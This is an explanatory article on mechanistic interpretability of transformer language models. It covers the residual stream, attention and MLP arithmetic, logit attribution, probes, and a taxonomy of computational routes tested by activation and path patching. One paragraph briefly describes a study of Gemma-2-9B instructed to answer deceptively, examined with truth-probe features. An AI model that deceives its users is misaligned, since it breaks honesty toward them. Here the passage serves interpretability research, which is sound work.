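# Circuit-level routes in language models: latent states, candidate sets, abstractions and gates

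## How a transformer gets from a prompt to the next word

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most current ones are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Training rewards a transformer for correct predictions regardless of how it computes them, so different internal computations can produce the same correct answer. For example, a good model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

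Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to tell such cases apart by studying a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). They look for a route, which is a chain of causal steps inside the model by which some part of the input affects the output. The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic.

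### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Dallas prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one, but real splits are often less regular. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

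The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries. Every position in the prompt carries one such vector through all the layers. A layer does not replace the vector; it computes two updates, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP, and adds them:

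$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update}_{\ell} + \text{MLP update}_{\ell}$$

After the last layer, the vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the layers added there. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and carries information between layers. A layer's output stays available to every later layer unless another component cancels it by writing its negative, as a few heads and neurons appear to do.

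The model is "decoder-only", meaning that each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "is". At the start, that vector holds little more than the identity of the word "is", so attention heads have to move any information about Dallas there from earlier positions.

### Attention heads: where to look and what to copy

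Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and add their results into the stream. A head has two jobs that the mathematics keeps separate. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the query-key (QK) part decides how much position $i$ attends to each position $j$ up to and including itself:

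$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix and $d_k$ is the size of the head's key vectors. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which leaves positive weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head then adds at position $i$:

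$$\text{head update}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

A head at "is" might put a weight of 0.8 on "Dallas" and spread the rest over the other words. It then multiplies each word's vector by $W_{OV}$ and by that word's weight, and adds the results to the vector at "is". "Copying" is a loose word for this, because $W_{OV}$ passes on only some of the information in each vector. In a middle layer, the vector at "Dallas" may also already contain much more than the name of the city.

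What an attention head copies from a word depends on that word alone, and the position that receives it only sets the amount. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in very small models with a single attention layer. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### MLP neurons

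Attention moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer processes each position separately, using many neurons. In the original design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream's vector and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

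Most newer models have a gated version that Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. The most widely used form is SwiGLU; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A SwiGLU neuron takes two readings and multiplies them:

$$\text{neuron update} = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g)\,\times\,(x \cdot u)\,\times\, w_{\text{out}}$$

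The vectors $g$ ("gate") and $u$ ("up") define the readings, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the output vector. Training fixes all three. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. Suppose the up reading is 2. With a gate reading of 3, Swish gives about 2.86 and the neuron's activation is about 5.7. With a gate reading of −4, Swish gives about −0.07, the activation is about −0.14, and the neuron adds almost nothing. The input changes only the size and sign of the multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ that the neuron adds.

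Here, "gate" refers to arithmetic inside every such neuron. The word is also used in a separate sense for a component of a larger computation whose activity determines whether another computation takes effect.

### Adding up a logit

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head, every neuron and the original embedding.

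With vectors of three entries the arithmetic fits on a line. Let the column for "Austin" be (1, 2, 0), and let some head add (0.5, 0.75, 3) to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the head contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2.0 to the logit of "Austin". The 3 in the last entry does nothing for "Austin" directly, though if the head sits in an early layer, a later one may pick it up. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual name for this bookkeeping, direct logit attribution. For the whole prompt it might look like this, again with invented numbers:

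| Added at the final position by | "Austin" | "Houston" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A, carrying Texas-related information | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Head B, carrying information from "capital" | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Neurons that respond to Texas together with "capital" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| All other neurons | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Logit** | **6.0** | **3.2** |

Head A makes the second-largest contribution to the "Austin" logit but does not favour "Austin" over "Houston". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often work with the logit difference, which is 2.8 here between "Austin" and "Houston".

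### Why there are routes at all, and where the sum breaks down

Additivity also lets researchers take the computation apart into paths. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a stripped-down transformer that has two layers, one head in each, no MLPs, and no movement between positions, so that each head reduces to its OV matrix. Multiplying everything out gives

$$\text{logits} = xW_U + xW^{1}_{OV}W_U + xW^{2}_{OV}W_U + xW^{1}_{OV}W^{2}_{OV}W_U$$

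Each term is a path from input to output that goes through neither head, either head alone, or both in turn. The direct path involves no other word in the prompt, so it can only express which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The path through both heads is the interesting one for a prompt like the Dallas example, because the second head works on the first head's output.

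A real model also has attention weights that depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues handle these with a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second keeps them frozen at those values. In an attention-only model, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the expansion into paths holds. An early head can also affect the output by changing a later head's attention weights, but with the weights frozen, this effect does not appear as a term in the sum.

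Gating makes it harder to divide credit between heads. Suppose head A supplies a neuron's gate reading of 3 and contributes nothing to its up reading, while head B supplies the up reading of 2 and nothing to the gate. The product is zero with only one of the heads present and 5.7 with both, so no additive split of the 5.7 between them is correct. A model could use this sort of neuron to respond to the combination of "Texas" and "capital".

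Normalisation also makes each component's contribution depend on what the others write. Before each block, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector; the method in Llama 2 divides it by the root mean square of its entries. If a component writes something large and irrelevant that doubles the root mean square, it halves what every other component contributes to "Austin". In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that one can treat this step as a constant rescaling for a fixed input. That works for measuring contributions on a single prompt, but it is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a component, since the scale would then change.

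The final softmax also distorts the size of effects, because equal changes in the logit difference can change the probability by different amounts. If "Austin" and "Houston" were the only candidates, the logit difference of 2.8 would give "Austin" a probability of 94%. Without the neurons that respond to Texas and "capital" together, the difference falls to 0.3 and the probability to 57%, a drop of 37 percentage points. Adding a second group of the same strength to the original would raise the probability from 94% to 99.5%, a gain of about 5 points.

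*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that, for a given input, a linear map can reproduce a modern model's computation almost exactly. But the map is different for each input, so a breakdown into routes can be accurate for one prompt and still fail to predict what the model does when the prompt or an activation changes.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Engineers built the heads and neurons, but these may not be the easiest units in which to describe the model's information. A feature is a direction or unit of activity inside the model that stands for a describable property, such as "this text concerns Texas". Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the property.

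Single neurons often make poor features because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. For example, a plane has only two dimensions, but it can represent three features as arrows of length one set 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a reading along its own arrow gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which a nonlinear function can discard. If two features are active, their readings drop to 0.5 each. This works as long as few features are active at once, but at least one axis of the plane must take part in several features.

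Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field has assumed.

A circuit is the part of a model's computation graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a skill across a dataset, while others trace the features that lead to one output on one prompt. Either kind of circuit can contain several routes.

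### Readable is not the same as used

Since every layer writes into the same stream, one can apply the unembedding early. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_{\ell}) = \text{norm}(h_{\ell})\, W_U$$

It gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. In GPT-2, the early layers mostly produced nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones came closer to the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at a middle layer was "oreceptor", and the final prediction was "oregressive". In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" appeared as a prediction only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried the information needed to copy it through the earlier layers.

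The logit lens works badly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M it often returned the input word in more than half the layers. One reason is that a model may represent the same thing differently at different depths, so their tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measures how small changes at a layer affect the final vector, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to translate the layer's vectors into the final layer's terms. Its readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only single-token concepts.

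Even a perfect readout wouldn't show whether the model uses the information. "Texas" might be readable at some layer while nothing downstream depends on it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a clear case of this in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from an activation, to people's years of birth. Then they intervened, which means they changed an activation to see what changed downstream. They replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's.

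The plain probe estimated birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction that the researchers had optimised for the swap itself reduced it to 6.4. The plain probe had put its weight on directions in which activations barely vary, where tiny correlations with the target look important. Some of its apparent accuracy was surely overfitting, since it had 4,096 weights and the researchers scored it on the same 8,000 examples they had used to fit it. Overfitting cannot fully explain the failure, though, because it also occurred in a toy transformer for which they had enumerated every possible input up to a fixed length.

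In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less stark version in Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split a truth probe into features and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The features that ranked high for the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but measuring its size required an intervention.

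## Stating the possible routes before the experiment

An intervention can separate two explanations only if they predict different results for it. Before changing any activations, it therefore helps to list the routes that could have produced the answer. For example, a good model completes the prompt "The currency used in Kyoto is the" with "yen", and at least five kinds of route could produce that word.

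### Five routes to "yen"

A direct route copies or recalls the answer without computing an intermediate result. Its graph has a single arrow, (Kyoto, currency) → yen. Many heads and neurons may together implement that arrow, but none of them holds a result such as "Japan" that the answer depends on.

A latent state is an intermediate result that the model computes and then uses, but that the prompt does not state. Here the graph has two steps, Kyoto → Japan and then (Japan, currency) → yen. In the Dallas example, Texas would be the latent state.

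A candidate set is a group of possible outputs that the model represents at once and that later steps select from. The word "currency" and a rough representation of the region might activate yen, won and yuan together. The graph is then (currency, East Asia) → {yen, won, yuan} → yen, with another arrow from Kyoto into the selection step.

An abstraction is an internal representation shared by inputs that differ in wording, language or particular items. Later steps use it in the same way for all of these inputs. Drawn as a graph, this route has several arrows leading into one node. For example, "The currency used in", "the money people spend in" and a Japanese equivalent would all activate one representation of the currency relation, and one later step would combine it with the place.

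A gate is a component that controls whether another computation takes effect but doesn't supply the content of the answer. In a diagram, its arrow points to another arrow. For example, the step (Kyoto, currency) → yen might take effect only while some component signals that the place name is familiar. Otherwise, the model might answer "unknown".

### Copying from the prompt: induction heads

The direct route is the simplest of the five hypotheses, and each of the other four has to explain the results better than it does. Its best-understood form is copying from earlier in the prompt. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLPs complete this pattern with a pair of attention heads.

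The head in the first layer attends from each word to the word before it and copies information about that word forward. The vector at the first "sat" then contains a trace of "cat". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "cat" attends most to positions that contain such a trace of "cat". This leads it to "sat", and its OV part copies "sat" and raises that word's logit. If $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ is the OV matrix of the first head, the induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ includes the term

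$$x_i\, W_{QK}\,\left(x_{j-1}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\right)^{\top}$$

which is large when the words at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. One head has to work on another's output, so one-layer models have no induction heads. The trace of "cat" is an intermediate step of a kind, but it isn't a latent state. The prompt already states that "cat" came before "sat", and the trace only determines where the second head attends.

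This mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes it more likely to come next. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words that would be plausible next.

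Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when the models also acquired most of their ability to use a long context to improve their predictions. The researchers call the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

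They also suggest that some heads perform a looser version, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where the starred words only resemble the others. For example, the starred words might be translations of the others. Such a head would use an abstraction while copying. The study gives examples of this behaviour in larger models but does not prove the mechanism behind it.

### Recalling from the weights

The Kyoto prompt does not contain "yen", so the model has to get the word from its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP layers work as a memory. Without biases, an ungated MLP layer computes

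$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The "key" $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the "value" $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. The researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. For instance, one neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

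The link from keys to predictions was much weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value favoured most was the actual next word of its top passage for at most 3.5% of neurons. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but the match rate was close to zero in the lower layers. A layer also usually combines many entries rather than looking up one. Hundreds of neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

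In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a stored fact enters the model's computation. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's embeddings, and then restored one clean activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers turn a subject's name into stored properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

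They then tried to rewrite single facts, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris. They treated an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a table of keys and values, and changed it to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $k_*$ is the key for the subject, $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the desired value and the one the layer gave, and $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Using $C$ limits the damage to other facts. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard benchmark, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, which weakens the result as evidence about where the fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also showed that editing layers other than those where tracing places a fact can change it.

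A more detailed account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple", they describe three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add associated information to the last token of the subject. Applied to "Iron Man" in GPT-2, a logit-lens readout gave words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
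2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position extract the matching attribute from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

In 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer produced an update whose top word was the final answer. At the subject, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads did more than pass on the top-ranked word.

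This counts as a direct route because the model does not work out an intermediate fact. But the enriched subject contains many attributes, and the relation selects one of them, which is close to the definition of a candidate set.

The account may also not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the restoration experiment on several model families. GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model fitted the MLP account, but early attention layers mattered more in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so these two exceptions are not fully independent. Cutting the flow through those attention layers made little difference at first, and the effect appeared only when the researchers zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers.

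Even a tiny model can contain both copying and recall circuits. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits in a two-layer transformer that predicts Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. One is an induction head that copies transitions from the current sequence. Another uses summary statistics of the sequence to retrieve a memorised table of transitions through the MLPs.

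### What each route predicts

The table gives the predictions for the Kyoto prompt. A dash means that the hypothesis makes no prediction for that test.

| Route | Swap the intermediate | Remove "yen" before the selection | Change the wording or language | Force the suspected gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Putting Poland in place of Japan changes nothing | No substitute is ready | The route may fail, or other components may take over | No change |
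| Latent state | Putting Poland in place of Japan gives "złoty" | No substitute is ready | – | No change |
| Candidate set | A different set gives an answer from that set | Another member, such as "won", takes over | – | No change |
| Abstraction | Putting "language" in place of "currency" gives "Japanese" | – | The same swap works in every version | No change |
| Gate | The gate's state from a Warsaw prompt leaves "yen" in place | – | – | Shut: "yen" disappears. Open: whatever another route has computed comes through |

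To swap Japan for Poland, a researcher runs the model on the same prompt with "Warsaw" in place of "Kyoto", takes the part of the activation that represents the country, and puts it into the Kyoto run. If the output becomes "złoty", the model has probably used a latent state. However, the transplanted part may also contain traces of the word "Warsaw", and a direct link from "Warsaw" to "złoty" would give the same result. Merin (2026) found in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that every input token he tested left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. His protocol therefore removes the directions that encode the copied input before it swaps the computed value.

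If the output stays "yen", the route may be direct, or the researcher may have missed the place where the model represents the country. Transplanting the whole activation at "Kyoto" helps check for a missed location. If even that fails to produce "złoty", the swap came at the wrong position or layer, and the negative result is only weak evidence for a direct route.

The timing matters even more when removing "yen". Deleting "yen" from the final logits will always produce a substitute, because every model has a second-ranked next word. The candidate-set hypothesis makes a stronger prediction, that "won" or "yuan" is already present before the selection and that weakening "yen" at that earlier stage causes the model to output one of them.

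For the change of language, Japanese is a better test than French. French spells "Kyoto" and "yen" as English does, so a direct link between the two words could still work after translation, whereas Japanese writes them as 京都 and 円. Right answers in both languages still wouldn't show that the model uses the same route, because it could have learned a separate one for each. The researcher has to take the currency representation from the English run and show that it has the same effect in the Japanese run.

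Turning off a suspected gate should remove "yen", but so would deleting the information about Kyoto. The researcher can distinguish the two by forcing the component on in other prompts. A gate lets through "złoty" for Warsaw, and perhaps a wild guess for an invented town. If the component promotes "yen" in all of these prompts, it is supplying content.

### Other ways to sort circuits

Most papers name circuits after a component, such as the induction head, or after a task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that studies draw circuits under different assumptions and at different levels of detail.

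*S^3martCirc* (2026) attempts something more general by dividing the parts of a circuit into those that transform information and those that pass it on. It finds both kinds in two quite different tasks, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and predicting the last letter of an acronym. In the Kyoto example, an MLP that turns "Kyoto" into "Japan" transforms information, and a head that carries "Japan" to the last position passes it on. The division does not show whether "Japan" is an intermediate result or one of several candidates.

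*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) cites work that sorts the joins in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs either one, and an ADDER gate sums them. This is useful for planning ablations, because removing only one input of an OR gate changes nothing. A gate as the table defines it resembles an AND gate, except that an AND gate does not distinguish the input that carries the answer from the other input.

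The most ambitious proposal is AlgEval, from Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*. They want researchers to build a library of "algorithmic primitives", the basic operations that a model combines into longer procedures. Examples include retrieving from a key-value memory and detecting duplicates. Researchers would pair the primitives with simple tasks that require them and mechanisms that carry them out, then study how the primitives combine and use ablations to check their roles.

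Their case study also begins with hypotheses. They gave two Llama-3.1 models a description of connected rooms and asked whether a certain path existed. A model might search breadth-first, visiting all the neighbouring rooms before going deeper, or depth-first, following one branch to its end. The researchers assumed that each layer performs one search step, and took the two rooms with the most similar representations in a layer as that layer's step. On average, the resulting sequence matched 18% of the steps of a breadth-first search and 24% of the steps of a depth-first one. They concluded that the models probably use neither. I think this conclusion is tentative, because a search spread differently over the layers would also fail this comparison, and the researchers relied on attention patterns and similarities without intervening on the models.

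Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) add the interventions in a follow-up, *AlgoTrace*. They sorted activations from a model's written reasoning into 50 clusters and had GPT-4o label them from the surrounding text. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads and injected the average into the model as it worked. The vector for "go to the nearest neighbour", for example, made the model use that strategy more often on route-planning problems. This shows that the vectors have an effect, but such a vector could either open a gate for the strategy or be an abstract representation of it.

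Circuits can also be studied with network motif analysis, a method from systems biology that counts wiring patterns and ignores what the nodes mean. An informal analysis applied it to 99 public attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that influenced one another on a single prompt. It compared the count of each three-node pattern with the count in randomly rewired graphs in which every node kept the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. The feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, was more common than chance in all 99 graphs, by about 26 standard deviations on average. There were no cycles, because the forward order of the layers rules them out.

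We would expect a feedforward loop if B were a latent state between A and C, and A also had a direct route to C. For example, Dallas (A) could lead to Austin (C) both through Texas (B) and directly. But B could equally be a gate or another representation of A. Counting feedforward loops can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure what happens when B changes.

None of these schemes divides routes into latent states, candidate sets, abstractions and gates. That division is a working classification of roles, and the field has no agreed taxonomy. One circuit may fit several labels. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces a circuit with stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval in three model families. In the model studied in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), one input reaches the answer by a largely direct, copy-like route,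 while another first becomes part of an intermediate state. The labels are therefore safer to apply to single steps than to whole circuits.

### From hypotheses to an experiment

Once the hypotheses are on the table, they largely determine the prompts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give a good example. They studied how a model answers "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and the things they love. All three of their hypotheses are forms of copying from the prompt:

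- The positional mechanism keeps track of where the pair stands in the list, and retrieves the item from that place.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, and retrieves the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the item itself.

On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer. So the researchers built pairs of prompts for which the answers come apart:

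| | Pairs, in order | Question about |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Tim |
| Contrast | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | Ann |

They took the activation at the last token of the contrast prompt and put it into the run on the original prompt. If the activation encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the activation plays no part in the retrieval, the answer should stay "tea".

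The researchers also used longer lists, in which each group had three items instead of two. With 20 such groups, a small Gemma model relied on position at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Some earlier studies had used lists of two or three groups, which have almost no middle, and found only the positional mechanism. Because "pie" is also the finished answer to the contrast prompt, the patch might have carried that answer across, and the researchers needed a separate experiment to rule this out.

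The hypotheses also determine which token positions to test. Merin used prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" on Qwen2.5-7B. From layer 12 onwards, a probe could read the country at the last token with 92 to 100% accuracy, but replacing the whole activation there did not change the answer. At the city's name, swapping only the component for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than swapping a random component did. A researcher who tested only the last token would have wrongly concluded that the model does not use the country.

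The outcome measure also has to fit the route. The logit difference between "yen" and "złoty" suits the swap of Japan for Poland, but it is a bad measure for a candidate set. Suppose that weakening "yen" lowers its logit from 6 to 1, while "won" stays at 4 and "złoty" at 1. The difference between "yen" and "złoty" falls from 5 to 0, but this doesn't show the important result, which is that "won" now comes first. For a gate, the natural comparison is between the answer and the model's default output, such as "unknown".

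*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average each connection's importance over a dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. If the model recalls the currency directly for famous cities but first recalls the country for obscure ones, averaging would merge the two routes into a single circuit that the model may never use.

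Finally, how a person would solve a problem is an unreliable guide to which hypotheses to list. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested a transformer whose answers depend on three inputs. A formula for the task suggests first combining the inputs into an intermediate value. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do the task, and found one that kept about 28% of the possible links between positions and gave the exact answer 93% of the time. They found little evidence that the inputs were combined into a single intermediate value before reaching the output positions.

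## Finding the components that matter

A researcher can use the predictions for the Kyoto prompt only if they know where the model represents Japan, or which components raise the logit of "yen". Researchers call the search for these locations and components localisation. It produces a shortlist of heads, neurons or features, and later experiments test each one's role.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different prompt. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is "The currency used in Kyoto is the", and the contrast prompt has "Warsaw" in place of "Kyoto". The procedure is:

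1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and record the logit difference between "yen" and "złoty".
3. Run the contrast prompt again, overwrite one activation with the stored one, and let the model recompute everything downstream.
4. Repeat step 3 for each layer, position or head of interest.

Suppose the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the contrast prompt, and that overwriting the vector at "Warsaw" in layer 10 raises it from −3 to 3. The recovery score expresses this as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

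$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{contrast}}{\text{clean} - \text{contrast}} = \frac{3 - (-3)}{5 - (-3)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Scores can fall outside this range, for example when a patch removes a component that was making "yen" less likely.

The score reflects only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts ask about a currency, so a head that carries "currency" to the last position has nearly the same output in both runs. It scores about 0 even if the model can't answer without it. To find that head, the researcher needs a contrast prompt that asks for something else about Kyoto, such as its language.

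A high score may also be trivial. Patching the last layer's vector at the last position always gives 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. Changes in the score across layers and positions are more informative. If the score is near 1 at the city's name up to layer 15, and near 1 at the last position from layer 20 onwards, attention heads in the layers between probably moved the information.

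Putting a clean activation into the contrast run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring back "yen" when everything else comes from the Warsaw prompt. Putting a contrast activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for "yen". The same formula works for both, but in the necessity test a score of 1 means the patch did no damage.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose heads A and B both carry information about Japan, and the researcher patches only head A:

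| | Clean activation into contrast run | Contrast activation into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Difference rises from −3 to 5: A looks sufficient | Difference stays at 5: A looks unnecessary |
| The model needs both heads | Difference stays at −3: A looks insufficient | Difference falls from 5 to −3: A looks necessary |

In each row, one of the tests misses a head that the model uses. A researcher should therefore run both tests before dismissing a component, and sometimes patch several heads together.

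### Path patching and cheaper estimates

Activation patching changes what every later component receives from a head, so it does not show which of those components matters. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes path patching as overwriting the activation on a single edge with its value on a contrast prompt. To test the edge from head A to head B, the researcher subtracts A's clean output from what B reads and adds A's contrast output. All other components still receive A's clean output. The researcher can also limit the change to B's query, key or value input.

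In 2023, Wang and colleagues used path patching to map a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like the earlier example, in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and send a signal to the value input of "S-inhibition" heads. The S-inhibition heads then change the queries of "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. Ordinary patching would flag all these heads as important, but path patching also shows that the S-inhibition heads affect which tokens the name movers attend to.

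Testing every edge takes many runs, because each edge needs its own run for every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 edges if one counts the receiving head's query, key and value inputs separately.

Gradients can be used to estimate the effect of patching with less compute. A single backward pass gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher on the clean prompt than on the other prompt and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect of patching it is 0.8. This estimate is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between the two activations, so integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points in between. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used ten backward passes for this.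 They got better results from one pass with RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear operations constant so that the model becomes linear around the prompt.

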